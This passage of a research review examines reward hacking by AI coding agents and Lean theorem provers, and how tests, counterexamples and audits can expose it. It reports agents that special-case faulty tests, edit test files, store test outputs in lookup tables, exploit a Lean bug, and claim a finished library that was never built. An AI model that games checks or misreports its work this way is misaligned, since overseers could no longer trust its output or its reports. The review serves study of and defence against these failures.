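Of the 12 runs with tests, 7 bypassed or lacked part of the library, compared with none of the 6 runs without tests. One of the seven produced a single 1,758-line file and no library, although the agent's final message described a finished library and reported 222 passes.

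To confirm whether the demo used the library's code, the team ran a no-op check, replacing a library function with one that did nothing and rerunning the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after the team disabled the library's resizing code. The same change to a Claude library that the demo did use made 12 of the 29 tests fail. The check's results matched those of the inspection in all twelve cases where the library contained code that the demo appeared not to use.

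One run suggests that having the tests available was not enough to cause the problem. A GPT-5.5 agent opened the test command's help page once but never ran the suite. It built a library with all four parts and scored 161, within the range of the runs without tests.

This agent didn't build a demo, and neither did any of the six agents without tests. To score those seven libraries, the team had to write small applications that used them. These agents could have left out parts of the library, but they had no demo in which to duplicate its functions. All 11 runs that used the tests included a demo, and 7 of those runs had a bypassed or missing part. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of reading test results from the effect of having to build a demo for the tests to run on. Asking agents for a demo without giving them the tests would separate the two.

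The tests also helped. Without them, each library lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. With the tests and the warning, Claude scored 222 in all three runs, and its demo used the library throughout. But when Claude had the tests, it neglected things they didn't cover. All three of its runs without the tests included unit tests and the file needed to publish the library as a package, while none of the six with the tests included either.

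The Microsoft team does not call this reward hacking. A correct library would pass all 222 tests, the agents couldn't read the tests' code, and nobody told them that passing was the goal. In the team's view, the agents passed a valid check without delivering what the user had asked for, which differs from exploiting a faulty check. Under the broad definition of reward hacking, these runs would still count, because the product passed the tests without meeting the request. The team also leaves open whether the agents knew they were falling short of the request. One GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests it knew, but several agents reported finished libraries in terms that suggest they hadn't noticed the gap.

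The study gave agents either the full list of test results or nothing, so it doesn't show which part of the feedback mattered. The team proposes testing intermediate versions, including one that returns only the number of tests passed and one that gives a verdict only at the end.

### How newer models behave on impossible tasks

The models in ImpossibleBench and in the IBM experiment are now old. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested more recent ones on 20 small Python tasks. Each task had four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. For example, one task asked for Gregorian leap years, but its faulty test required True for 1900, which was not a leap year.

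The agents could read and run all five tests. Ozer and Nti told them to follow the specification and not to modify the test file, and said that the task would be accepted when every test passed. An agent counted as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote a solution that passed the faulty test.

| Model | Cheated, out of 120 runs | Edited the test file | Explained the conflict clearly, among runs that cheated |
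|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 0 |

In 97% of the runs where the agent cheated, both of Ozer and Nti's judge models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7, found that the agent had recognised the conflict in its reasoning. Kimi K3 usually told the user about the conflict and asked for a correction to the test. Gemini 3.6 Flash never explained the conflict, and in one case it added a line that returned the wrong answer the test required for exactly the tested input.

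These rates are not directly comparable with the main results of ImpossibleBench, where the default prompt told agents to stop if they found a flawed test. Ozer and Nti's instruction is closer to the loosest prompt in ImpossibleBench, which asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all tests. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting contest problems with that prompt, so GPT-5.6's rate of 86% is not a clear sign of change.

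The improvement looks larger for Claude models. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on half of the conflicting real issues in ImpossibleBench despite the strict prompt. The newer models did not cheat under a looser prompt, although their tasks were much simpler. Results for models between those two generations are mixed. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview had a hacking rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when the prompt discouraged hacking. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

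### Does it help to withhold or protect the tests?

If seeing the tests shows agents how to cheat, hiding them should reduce cheating. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the unaltered issues.

On an impossible task, hiding the test almost inevitably reduces cheating. Returning True for 1900 contradicts the specification, and an agent that can't see the test requiring it has little reason to do so. On an ordinary task, an honest mistake can pass a weak test by accident, whether or not the model sees the test. That is probably why so many of the newly accepted patches in the IBM experiment were wrong even under pass/fail feedback. Hiding the test in that experiment also reduced the number of correct patches. Claude's total fell from 8 to 5 or 6, depending on whether it still got hints, and GPT-4o's fell from 9 to 5, though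 these numbers are too small to be conclusive.

Making the tests read-only is a milder measure that lets the agent use them to find its mistakes but not edit them. Zhong and colleagues found that this restored performance on the unaltered issues. It also worked well against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly edited test files. However, an agent can still special-case a tested input in its own code, and newer models seem to do that more often than edit tests. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, only 27 of the 467 runs that cheated edited the tests. The other 440 changed the solution to fit the faulty test.

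An agent can work with tests it can read while someone else uses different tests to decide whether to accept the result. Ozer and Nti recommend checking the final program against hidden tests derived from the specification. The agent still gets detailed feedback for debugging, and the hidden tests catch special cases that fit only the visible tests. In *Building to the Test*, more tests of the demo's behaviour would not have been enough, because the agent had put the code in the wrong place. A useful final check would have had to install the library in a new application.

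### Does it help to give the agent a way out?

If agents cheat because they keep failing, they should cheat less when they have an acceptable alternative to passing. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting issues fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a relatively small loss of performance on the unaltered issues. The agents could still read the tests, so they had the same information about how to cheat as before.

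The same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found large differences between models when they offered a way out of three kinds of impossible task. The OpenAI and xAI models cheated much less, while the others cheated about as often as before or slightly more. The option reduced cheating more on an office task with a missing file than on the coding problems.

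Clearer instructions can have an even larger effect. On the conflicting contest problems, the strictest prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, though o3 still cheated on 33%. The prompt mattered less on the real issues, where GPT-5 cheated on 66% with a looser prompt and 54% with the strict one. Ozer and Nti added a sentence to their instructions saying that the specification overrode any contradictory test, and that the agent should leave such a test failing and report it. With it, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. Without it, the five models that cheated did so in 88% of the matching runs.

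This result suggests that many of the agents had resolved an ambiguous instruction in favour of the tests. They had learned that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, and nobody had told them what to do if that conflicted with the specification. It also shows that knowing exactly how to pass a faulty test doesn't make an agent do it. But someone has to anticipate the conflict to write an instruction for it, and the instruction doesn't stop code with an accidental bug from passing a weak test.

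Ozer and Nti also tested the motive more directly by adding a description of repeated failure and criticism to some prompts. Among the three models that cheated in their original sample, the cheating rate rose from 68% to 86%, although the agents had no new information about the tests. When the prompt instead threatened to shut the model down, the rate was 67%. This comparison by type of pressure was exploratory, but their preregistered test combined the two types and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The prompt also mixed failure with criticism, and the agents read about past failures that they had not necessarily experienced.

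In ImpossibleBench, models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy issues than on those of hard ones. This seems to count against failure as the motive, since frustration with difficult work should lead to more cheating on hard issues. But an agent may finish the solvable part of an easy issue quickly and then spend its remaining attempts failing only the contradictory test, while on a hard issue it may never get that far. Zhong and colleagues note that even a shortcut can require a good understanding of the codebase.

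On impossible tasks, the evidence suggests that failure messages encourage gaming more by giving agents a reason to do it than by revealing what the tests contain, mainly because the agents could already read the tests and the messages added little information. This could change when the test files are hidden and failure messages are the agent's only source of information about them. A message that includes the failing input and its expected output then gives the agent both a reason to add a special case and the values to put in it.

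## Do extra tests and fresh counterexamples close the gap?

A special case for a failing input helps a program pass only if the verifier later tests the program on the same input. A verifier could instead search for a new failing input after every attempt. Its messages would be just as detailed, but each one would add a requirement.

Researchers in program synthesis, which automatically constructs programs from a specification, have worked this way for about twenty years. Their method comes with a guarantee, but it needs a complete specification and a checker that can search every input. Large software projects usually have neither, so developers add tests instead, with mixed results.

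### Counterexample-guided synthesis, step by step

Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), described an early version of what researchers now call counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). A programmer writes a "sketch", which is a program with holes in it, and a simple reference program that serves as the specification. The synthesizer then fills the holes:

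1. Pick a random input.
2. Find a candidate program that agrees with the specification on every input collected so far. If there is none, report that the sketch has no solution.
3. Search all inputs for one on which the candidate and the specification disagree.
4. If there is none, return the candidate. Otherwise, add this counterexample to the collection and go back to step 2.

Suppose the specification is the Gregorian leap-year rule, and the candidates are all programs that test only whether a year is divisible by 4, by 100 and by 400. These programs can distinguish only four kinds of year, represented by 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000. Each program returns True or False for each kind, so there are 16 possible behaviours.

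| Round | Answer added | Behaviours left | Candidate | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2023: False | 8 | `year % 4 == 0` | 1900 |
| 2 | 1900: False | 4 | `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0` | 2000 |
| 3 | 2000: True | 2 | `year % 400 == 0` | 2024 |
| 4 | 2024: True | 1 | `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)` | None |

The third candidate is wrong for almost every leap year, but it would have passed a fixed test suite containing only 2023, 1900 and 2000. The loop rejects it because step 3 searches all years, including ones the synthesizer has not yet seen.

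If the candidates included lookup tables, the loop could keep correcting one year at a time. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes a sketch that adds two 4-bit numbers by looking up the answer in a table that starts empty. The loop needed 256 rounds, one for each possible input. A lookup table can therefore pass, but only once every entry is correct.

Most useful programs needed far fewer counterexamples. In the 2006 experiments, the synthesizer took 59 rounds to complete a program that reverses the bits of a 64-bit word, although the program has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. The number of rounds grew with the number of unknown bits in the sketch, not with the number of inputs. Solar-Lezama's explanation is that a few inputs usually cover all the corner cases, and a program that handles those tends to be correct on every input. This is an empirical hypothesis, and people can construct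 sketches that violate it.

### When the loop must end in a correct program

Each counterexample eliminates the current candidate. No input can be a counterexample twice, because every later candidate must meet the specification on that input. So if there are finitely many candidates or finitely many inputs, the loop must stop. It then returns a program that meets the specification on every input, or reports that no candidate does.

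This guarantee requires an exhaustive search in step 3. Solar-Lezama's tool searches only inputs up to a chosen size, so its guarantee covers only those inputs.

With infinitely many candidates and inputs, the loop may never stop. In one of Solar-Lezama's examples, the hole is an integer whose binary digits must alternate between 0 and 1 forever. No integer satisfies this, but there is always a longer one that fits all the counterexamples so far.

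In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, Jha and Seshia (2015) asked whether a better choice of counterexample would help in the infinite case. They proved that using the smallest counterexample instead of an arbitrary one doesn't enlarge the range of programs the loop can find, whether or not the learner's memory is limited. Restricting counterexamples to those no larger than the correct examples seen so far makes the loop weaker if memory is unlimited. If memory is limited, the restriction lets the loop find some programs it otherwise couldn't, but prevents it from finding others.

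For finite sets of candidates, Jha and Seshia show that the number of counterexamples the loop may need is at least the "teaching dimension", the number of labelled examples a teacher needs to single out the hardest program in the set. In the leap-year example it is four, one year of each kind, and the loop happened to draw one of those at random.

These theorems concern what a learner can eventually find, so a small, readable counterexample may still help a language model with only ten attempts more than a large one would.

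### A complete search of the wrong specification

If the reference program had followed the Julian calendar, the loop in the table would have stopped in the first round and returned `year % 4 == 0`. An exhaustive search would have confirmed that answer for every year.

CEGIS guarantees that the program agrees with the specification, so any mistake in the specification carries over to the program. Jha and Seshia assume that the source of the answers is always right.

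*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed check can remain effective as models improve, so developers must keep rebuilding the verifier. Its team did some of this without new tests, by filtering out tasks whose instructions and tests didn't match and monitoring how agents arrived at their patches. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that agents passed by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share they passed cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

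### Testing features separately and together

SpecBench (Zhao et al., May 2026) measures how well visible tests predict whether a large program works. It has 30 tasks, from a JSON parser with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and can run a visible suite, which averages 59 tests and checks each feature separately. A held-out suite averages 93 tests and checks the same features in combination. For a SQL database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a held-out test might require all three in one query.

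All the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. The gap between the two scores was larger for weaker models and tended to be larger for longer programs. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks with reference solutions over 25,000 lines. However, length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

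Zhao and colleagues let the agent also see tests of combinations of features, while keeping the held-out suite the same. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, but grew by 25 points on a C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. They suggest that the extra tests help when an agent can combine the features but has had no reason to. On the compiler, the larger suite placed conflicting requirements on closely connected parts of the code, and the agent struggled to meet them all.

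The SQL task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth 9 points, so the improvement amounts to about three tests per run.

The gap can also shrink when the program hasn't improved. Suppose an agent passes every single-feature test and 40% of combination tests, whether visible or held out. If the visible suite has only single-feature tests and the held-out suite has only combination tests, the gap is 60 points. If combination tests then replace half of the visible suite, the visible score drops to 70% and the gap to 30 points. Zhao and colleagues describe only the changes in the gap for this experiment, so the held-out scores may have changed by less than the gap did.

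The experiment also does not separate the two meanings of a richer verifier, because the added tests both imposed new requirements and gave the agent more test cases to fit. A cleaner comparison would add the same tests in both conditions and let the agent read them in only one.

### Longer search and the 2,900-line lookup table

In SpecBench, more rounds of work did not close the gap, as we would expect them to if agents began with rough programs and gradually made them coherent. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and the largest gaps often grew. With Codex and Claude Code, the gap started fairly small and increased in later rounds. A strategy that always kept the best version so far had a steadier gap but did not eliminate it.

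Zhao and colleagues had found a similar trend in an earlier study of 43 tasks that asked agents to speed up code for graphics processors. The agents could measure the speed of each piece of code on its own, while the researchers also measured the training speed of a whole model that used it. The gap between the success rates on these two measures grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The researchers label a case reward hacking whenever the piece gets faster and the whole model does not. That can happen without cheating, for example if the piece accounts for little of the total running time.

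The clearest exploit in SpecBench came from the C compiler task. A Codex agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up the source code it was given in the table and produced a program that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program, AIDE, keeps many versions and favours those with the highest visible scores, so it chose the table. The model's weights never changed, so selection by test score alone replaced a partly working compiler with one that couldn't compile anything new.

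Given more tests, the agent would only have made the table longer, but a single unseen program would have made the table fail. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a defence of this kind. In one attack on an early version of the benchmark, a cache of stored outputs made an encryption function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The verifier now changes the inputs on every timed call, so stored outputs no longer match. In many of the benchmark's tasks, agents also get public checks but are graded mostly on different, hidden cases.

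### Is the gap mostly exploitation?

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but when they inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and failures to make features work together were much more common. One SQL database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Each part worked separately, and Zhao and colleagues say the agent was not deliberately hacking. A large gap is therefore good evidence that the visible tests overstate a program's quality, but weak evidence that an agent tried to game them.

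Even a large test suite can leave a gap. Under human supervision, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line compiler against a suite of over 900 C programs that developers commonly use to test compilers. The compiler passed the whole suite, but on SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones.

In nearly all the failures, the compiler accepted invalid C code that it should have rejected, such as a function call with too many arguments. The 900 programs were all valid, so another thousand like them would not have exposed the problem. SpecBench's held-out suite includes 150 tests from the suite used to develop the compiler, so the gap would have been larger on unfamiliar tests alone.

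### What program repair showed in 2015

Research on program repair had already found that both the number and the kind of tests matter. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues studied 998 buggy programs that students wrote for six small exercises in an introductory C course. They used two tools to repair the programs, the evolutionary GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, which tries random single edits. Each exercise had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment, and a tool called KLEE generated most of the other to exercise every branch of a reference solution.

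The repair programs used the instructor's tests, and Smith and colleagues then ran the held-out KLEE tests on the patched programs. The median patch passed every test used in the repair but only 75% of the held-out tests. If a program already passed most of its tests before the repair, a patch was more likely to break held-out behaviour than to fix it.

Smith and colleagues also repeated the repairs with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the instructor's tests. With more tests, both repair programs clearly tended to produce patches that did better on the held-out suite, though the number of tests explained little of the variation between individual patches.

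They then swapped the suites, repairing with the KLEE tests and evaluating with the instructor's. The patches generalised much worse, even though the KLEE tests covered every branch of the reference solution. One exercise asked for the median of three numbers. GenProg produced a patch that usually returned the third number when the second was smaller than the first. Only one of the six KLEE tests met that condition, and its inputs were 2, 0 and 1, so the third number was the median. The patch passed all six tests, but it returned 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8.

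The students overfitted too, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between them and the repair programs. The students could submit as often as they liked before the deadline, but learned only how many tests they had passed. So people can overfit a small test suite without seeing any failing inputs.

### New counterexamples can be wrong

In CEGIS, the reference program supplies the right answer for every new input, but someone who adds tests to ordinary software must work out the expected answer and check that the input is allowed.

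In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong programs among submissions that AtCoder, a programming contest site, had accepted. They gave coding agents only the statement and one correct solution for each of 106 problems and asked them to write difficult tests. They then ran the tests on 20,375 accepted submissions. The tests from one agent, Codex, exposed 589 wrong programs (2.9%), and those from five agents together exposed 906.

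These are the counts after checking. Xie and colleagues dropped another 1,094 submissions because they failed only on inputs that broke the problem's rules, such as a graph with a loop where none was allowed. They also withdrew 125 of Codex's findings after comparing the outputs of more accepted programs, because most of those programs agreed with the submission that Codex's test had marked wrong.

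Codex's new tests also missed 1,136 faulty programs that AtCoder's official tests had caught. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend using the new tests in addition to the official ones.

### Counting hackable tasks

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, first posted in June 2026 and later expanded, applies similar checks to tasks used to train and evaluate coding agents. It defines an exploit as a patch that passes a task's tests but behaves differently from the reference solution, which is the developers' own fix. A task is hackable if it has at least one exploit.

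The audit covered 49 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 received each issue, its tests and the start of the reference solution, and wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. At least one patch passed on 14 tasks (28.6%). On three of these, the only passing patches were the reference solution or a trivial rewording of it. The audit compared the other patches with the reference by running both on 6 to 12 inputs per task. Excluding the three tasks left 11 hackable tasks (22.4%).

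The mistake is more common when the attacker can't see the reference solution. In that setting, 31% of the passing "exploits" by the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 were the reference solution. If the correct fix is short, it may be the easiest way to pass the tests, so a passing patch shouldn't be counted as an exploit just because the attacker was trying to write one.

Unchecked flags can also look convincing in other data. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, agents solved the 14 flagged tasks 14.1 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. This is limited evidence that agents benefited from weak tests, because random sets of flags produced a gap that large 8% of the time. The gap fell to 7.6 points once the audit removed the three false positives.

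The rate also depends on the attacker. With the same instructions as Sonnet 4, Sonnet 5.5 found exploits on an average of 57.8% of the tasks over three runs. However, a patch that differs from the reference may still be acceptable. Sonnet 5.5 produced a patch that differed from the reference on an input described in the issue for only 21.8% of the tasks.

This caveat applies to the 873 worked training examples discussed earlier. A model reviewed the 169 whose patches differed from the real fix on a case in the bug report, and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. The 60 judged wrong make up only about 7% of the 873. No person checked these judgements.

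### Why most of the repair tests failed

The audit also used Claude Sonnet 4 to write tests meant to block the exploits, and ran each test on the reference solution. The reference solution failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%). Adding those 65 tests to a training environment would have penalised correct work.

Six failing tests, examined closely, each had a separate bug. One imported a class from the wrong place, another passed the same argument twice, and a third expected a function that encodes special characters to decode them. These are ordinary programming mistakes, but a model acting as judge had approved all six tests, so reading a test is not a reliable way to catch them.

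A useful repair test must pass on the reference solution and fail on the exploit. Some tests passed on both, so they did not block the exploit. In one version of the experiment, the judge marked seven of eight hackable tasks as fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one.

Checking both conditions by running the code makes repair feasible. In a later, larger pass over the same training dataset, the audit produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes. The audit did not include training a model on the repaired tasks, so the effect on what models learn is unknown. It may not be large, since many more tests per task made almost no difference to held-out performance in Zhang's experiment.

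Manual repair also leaves gaps. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software issues, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. The audit then sampled 100 tasks from the new version. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked each task once without seeing the tests and once with them, and found exploits for 23. One task required code that could rewrite database queries in general, but the exploit consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

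## What have Lean provers learned to exploit, and did error messages help them?

Unlike a test suite, a Lean proof can show that a program meets its stated requirement on every input. Language models that write Lean proofs, known as provers, have still gotten false proofs accepted. They exploited badly written theorem statements and weaknesses in the software that researchers built around Lean's core.

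At least one of these models was trained without error messages, so detailed feedback wasn't necessary for learning to cheat. Error messages measurably help provers write honest proofs, but nobody has compared how often provers cheat with and without them.

### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file states a theorem and then gives its proof. This theorem says that the order of addition doesn't matter for natural numbers:

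```lean
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  omega
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. `omega` is a tactic, a command that builds part of a proof automatically, and it solves whole-number arithmetic. A program called the elaborator runs the tactics and produces a proof term, which spells out every logical step. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the term against the statement. The kernel rejects any term with an invalid step, so a faulty tactic can't make it accept a false theorem.

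If the proof is missing or incomplete, Lean reports what remains. The Lean Language Reference shows the error for this statement when nothing follows `by`:

```
unsolved goals
a b : Nat
⊢ a + b = b + a
```

The middle line lists what the prover may assume, and the symbol ⊢ marks the goal it still has to prove. Other errors name a tactic that failed or a lemma that doesn't exist, and give the line of the proof where the problem occurred.

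These messages are detailed, but they are less useful for cheating than the output of a failed software test. In the leap-year example, the test output reveals the expected answer for 2000, which a model could add to a lookup table that would pass the whole suite. An open goal in Lean is part of the problem itself, so a prover that closes it has made real progress. To cheat, the prover must get the file accepted without proving the goal, and the message contains no hint of how to do that. A bare pass/fail verdict can be more revealing, because a prover that adds a false assumption and sees the file pass has found a loophole.

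### Where a false proof can get through

Lean's kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, given the definitions and assumptions in the file. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes what can go wrong before and after that check. The main loopholes are in four places.

| Location | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal statement | The theorem's assumptions contradict each other | Compare the statement with the original problem |
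| Submitted file | The prover adds an assumption or redefines a term | Compare the file with the original and list the assumptions used |
| Software around the kernel | Lean hides an error and never records the theorem | Confirm that the theorem exists after compilation |
| Wider trusted base | The proof relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel | List the assumptions used |

The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The supposed disproof exploited an error in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. According to an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, another user reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction three days later, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after that report. The provers discussed below did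 not need a kernel bug.

### Proving the wrong statement

Translating a mathematical problem into Lean can change its meaning. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A translator can also leave out a condition, which may make the theorem false, or add one that makes it trivial.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks flagged 4,833 possible faults and proved that 398 of them were real, for instance by finding a counterexample to the theorem. Many of the versions overlap, so these counts don't give an error rate. Some faults make a problem easier and others make it impossible, so they can raise or lower scores.

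Contradictory assumptions are especially easy to exploit, since anything follows from a contradiction. An early version of one problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, was meant to assume that a pattern had no shorter period, but the assumption as written was easy to refute in Lean. A prover could therefore complete the proof without doing any combinatorics. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model released in April 2025, appears to have done something similar on `mathd_algebra_275`, a problem in the miniF2F collection of competition mathematics. The formal statement was wrong, and the model proved it by deriving a contradiction.

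That proof is valid in Lean, but it doesn't show that the model had learned to look for faulty statements. Proof by contradiction is a standard method, and a prover that uses it often will sometimes succeed only because the assumptions are inconsistent.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) provides better evidence of learning, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Reinforcement learning raised the verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found that models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. This happened in single-turn training, where the model could not read the verifier's messages and revise its program.

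Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and trained a model over several turns with verifier feedback. The pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because the tasks had changed, this result doesn't show whether the same feedback would have increased hacking on the original ones.

### The `apply?` bug

The best-known case of a prover exploiting Lean's software also involves DeepSeek-Prover-V2. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported that its largest model, with 671 billion parameters, solved 49 of 658 problems from PutnamBench, which is based on a university mathematics competition. A version with 7 billion parameters solved 13 problems that the large one had not. It often used two lemmas about the sizes of sets, `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, which did not appear in the large model's proofs. The paper described this under the heading of skill discovery by reinforcement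 learning and printed two examples in an appendix.

Lean users were already discussing the release in a thread titled *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, which Jiang (2025) had opened. On 1 May, Wang Jingting pointed out that both printed proofs used `apply?` and didn't seem to prove anything substantial. `apply?` suggests lemmas that might help someone who is still writing a proof. If none of them finishes the goal, it fills the gap with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean normally warns that a theorem uses `sorry`, but it didn't here.

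Several participants tested the proofs that day. The Kimina Lean Server, a checking tool, classified the first printed proof as incomplete. Another participant ran all the published miniF2F proofs in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and found no problems. Someone else then noticed that one of those proofs also contained `apply?`. A newer version of Lean did show the warning for it.

The next day, Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reduced three of the faulty proofs to a few lines. In a slightly simplified form, the example is:

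```lean
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

`False` is a statement that should have no proof, and a real proof of it would make every theorem provable. With Zhu's example, Lean 4.9.0 displayed no error or warning, and the automatic build succeeded. Even lean4checker, a tool for rechecking compiled proofs, reported no problem. This is what happened inside Lean:

1. `apply?` couldn't close the goal, so it inserted a "synthetic" `sorry`. Lean's code is supposed to use this kind only after reporting an error, but `apply?` had not reported one.
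2. `Type _` left a universe level unspecified. Lean sorts types into levels to avoid logical paradoxes, and this level did not appear in the theorem's statement, which is an error.
3. Lean hides errors that contain a synthetic `sorry`, to avoid reporting the same problem twice. It therefore hid the error about the level.
4. The hidden error still stopped the elaborator before it had recorded the theorem or issued the usual warning about `sorry`.

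The resulting file had no errors or warnings, but it also contained no theorem. The model's use of the `Cardinal` lemmas could cause the same error about levels as `Type _`.

The kernel had not accepted a false proof. Kim Morrison, another participant, showed that any later line that used `f` would fail, and called the problem a user interface bug. A program for grading students' homework caught the problem, reporting under Lean 4.9.0 that the submission did not contain the theorem.

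Lean 4.13.0 had already removed this form of the bug when DeepSeek released its model. Zhu found another form that still worked in the then-current version. Lean's developers fixed it within days, for version 4.20.0.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three affected DeepSeek proofs, one in miniF2F and two in PutnamBench. This count doesn't show how many of the small model's 13 additional solutions were false.

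### Pass/fail reward was enough

The training that Ren and colleagues describe did not include error messages. In reinforcement learning, a proof earned 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. Early in training, a second reward penalised proofs that left out lemmas from the model's own plan, but this penalty depended on the proof's structure, not on Lean's errors.

The small model also learned from accepted proofs through expert iteration. In this method, the current model attempts unsolved problems, and developers add any proofs Lean accepts to the next model's training data. A falsely accepted proof would therefore become an example to imitate. The small model then went through the same pass/fail reinforcement learning as the large one.

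So a prover can learn to exploit an obscure software bug without reading an error message. Ren and colleagues don't report how many such proofs the model wrote before and after training, so the case doesn't show how much training increased them. Zhu thinks the model found the bug through a very large number of random attempts and then exploited it, which fits how reward makes rare tricks more frequent.

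Ammanamanchi and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that provers trained with reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. The 671-billion-parameter model was trained with the same kind of reward but did not show the pattern with the `Cardinal` lemmas, and most of EleutherAI's attempts to teach coding models to hack, described earlier, had little success.

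### Searching for proofs without error messages

The small DeepSeek model kept its habit when other researchers used it. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, built a search method that deliberately withholds Lean's error messages from the prover. The search works as follows:

1. The model proposes several possible next steps in plain English.
2. It writes complete Lean proofs based on each step.
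3. Each step gets a score that combines the share of its proofs that compile with the model's own rating of the step.
4. The search spends more of its later attempts on steps with high scores, while still trying some of the others.

Vamshi and Yang compared this search with independent sampling, with the same number of proof attempts and without changing the model's weights. They then audited every compiled proof with Lean's command `#print axioms`, which lists the unproved assumptions a theorem depends on. A theorem that depends on `sorryAx`, the assumption behind `sorry`, has no complete proof. The table shows the results for the small DeepSeek model on 659 PutnamBench problems.

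| Method and attempts per problem | Accepted before audit | Incomplete | Remaining | Share incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| Search, 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 | 41% |
| Sampling, 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| Search, 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 | 43% |

The search more than doubled the number of incomplete proofs, but it also found many more proofs that passed the audit. At 128 attempts, the share of incomplete proofs was almost the same for both methods. At 32 attempts, it was higher with search, but with only 13 and 27 accepted proofs, that difference could easily be chance. Vamshi and Yang ran each condition once and do not attribute the exploits to the search. The search could still have contributed, because a step that leads to a false pass gets a higher score and therefore more attempts.

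The audit found no incomplete proofs from two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, even though they faced the same checks. A loophole and a reward for passing were not enough to make these models cheat. The audit also found no incomplete proofs on miniF2F, the only benchmark on which Vamshi and Yang tested a method that gives the prover error messages. Their exploit counts therefore can't show whether reading the messages would have made cheating more or less common.

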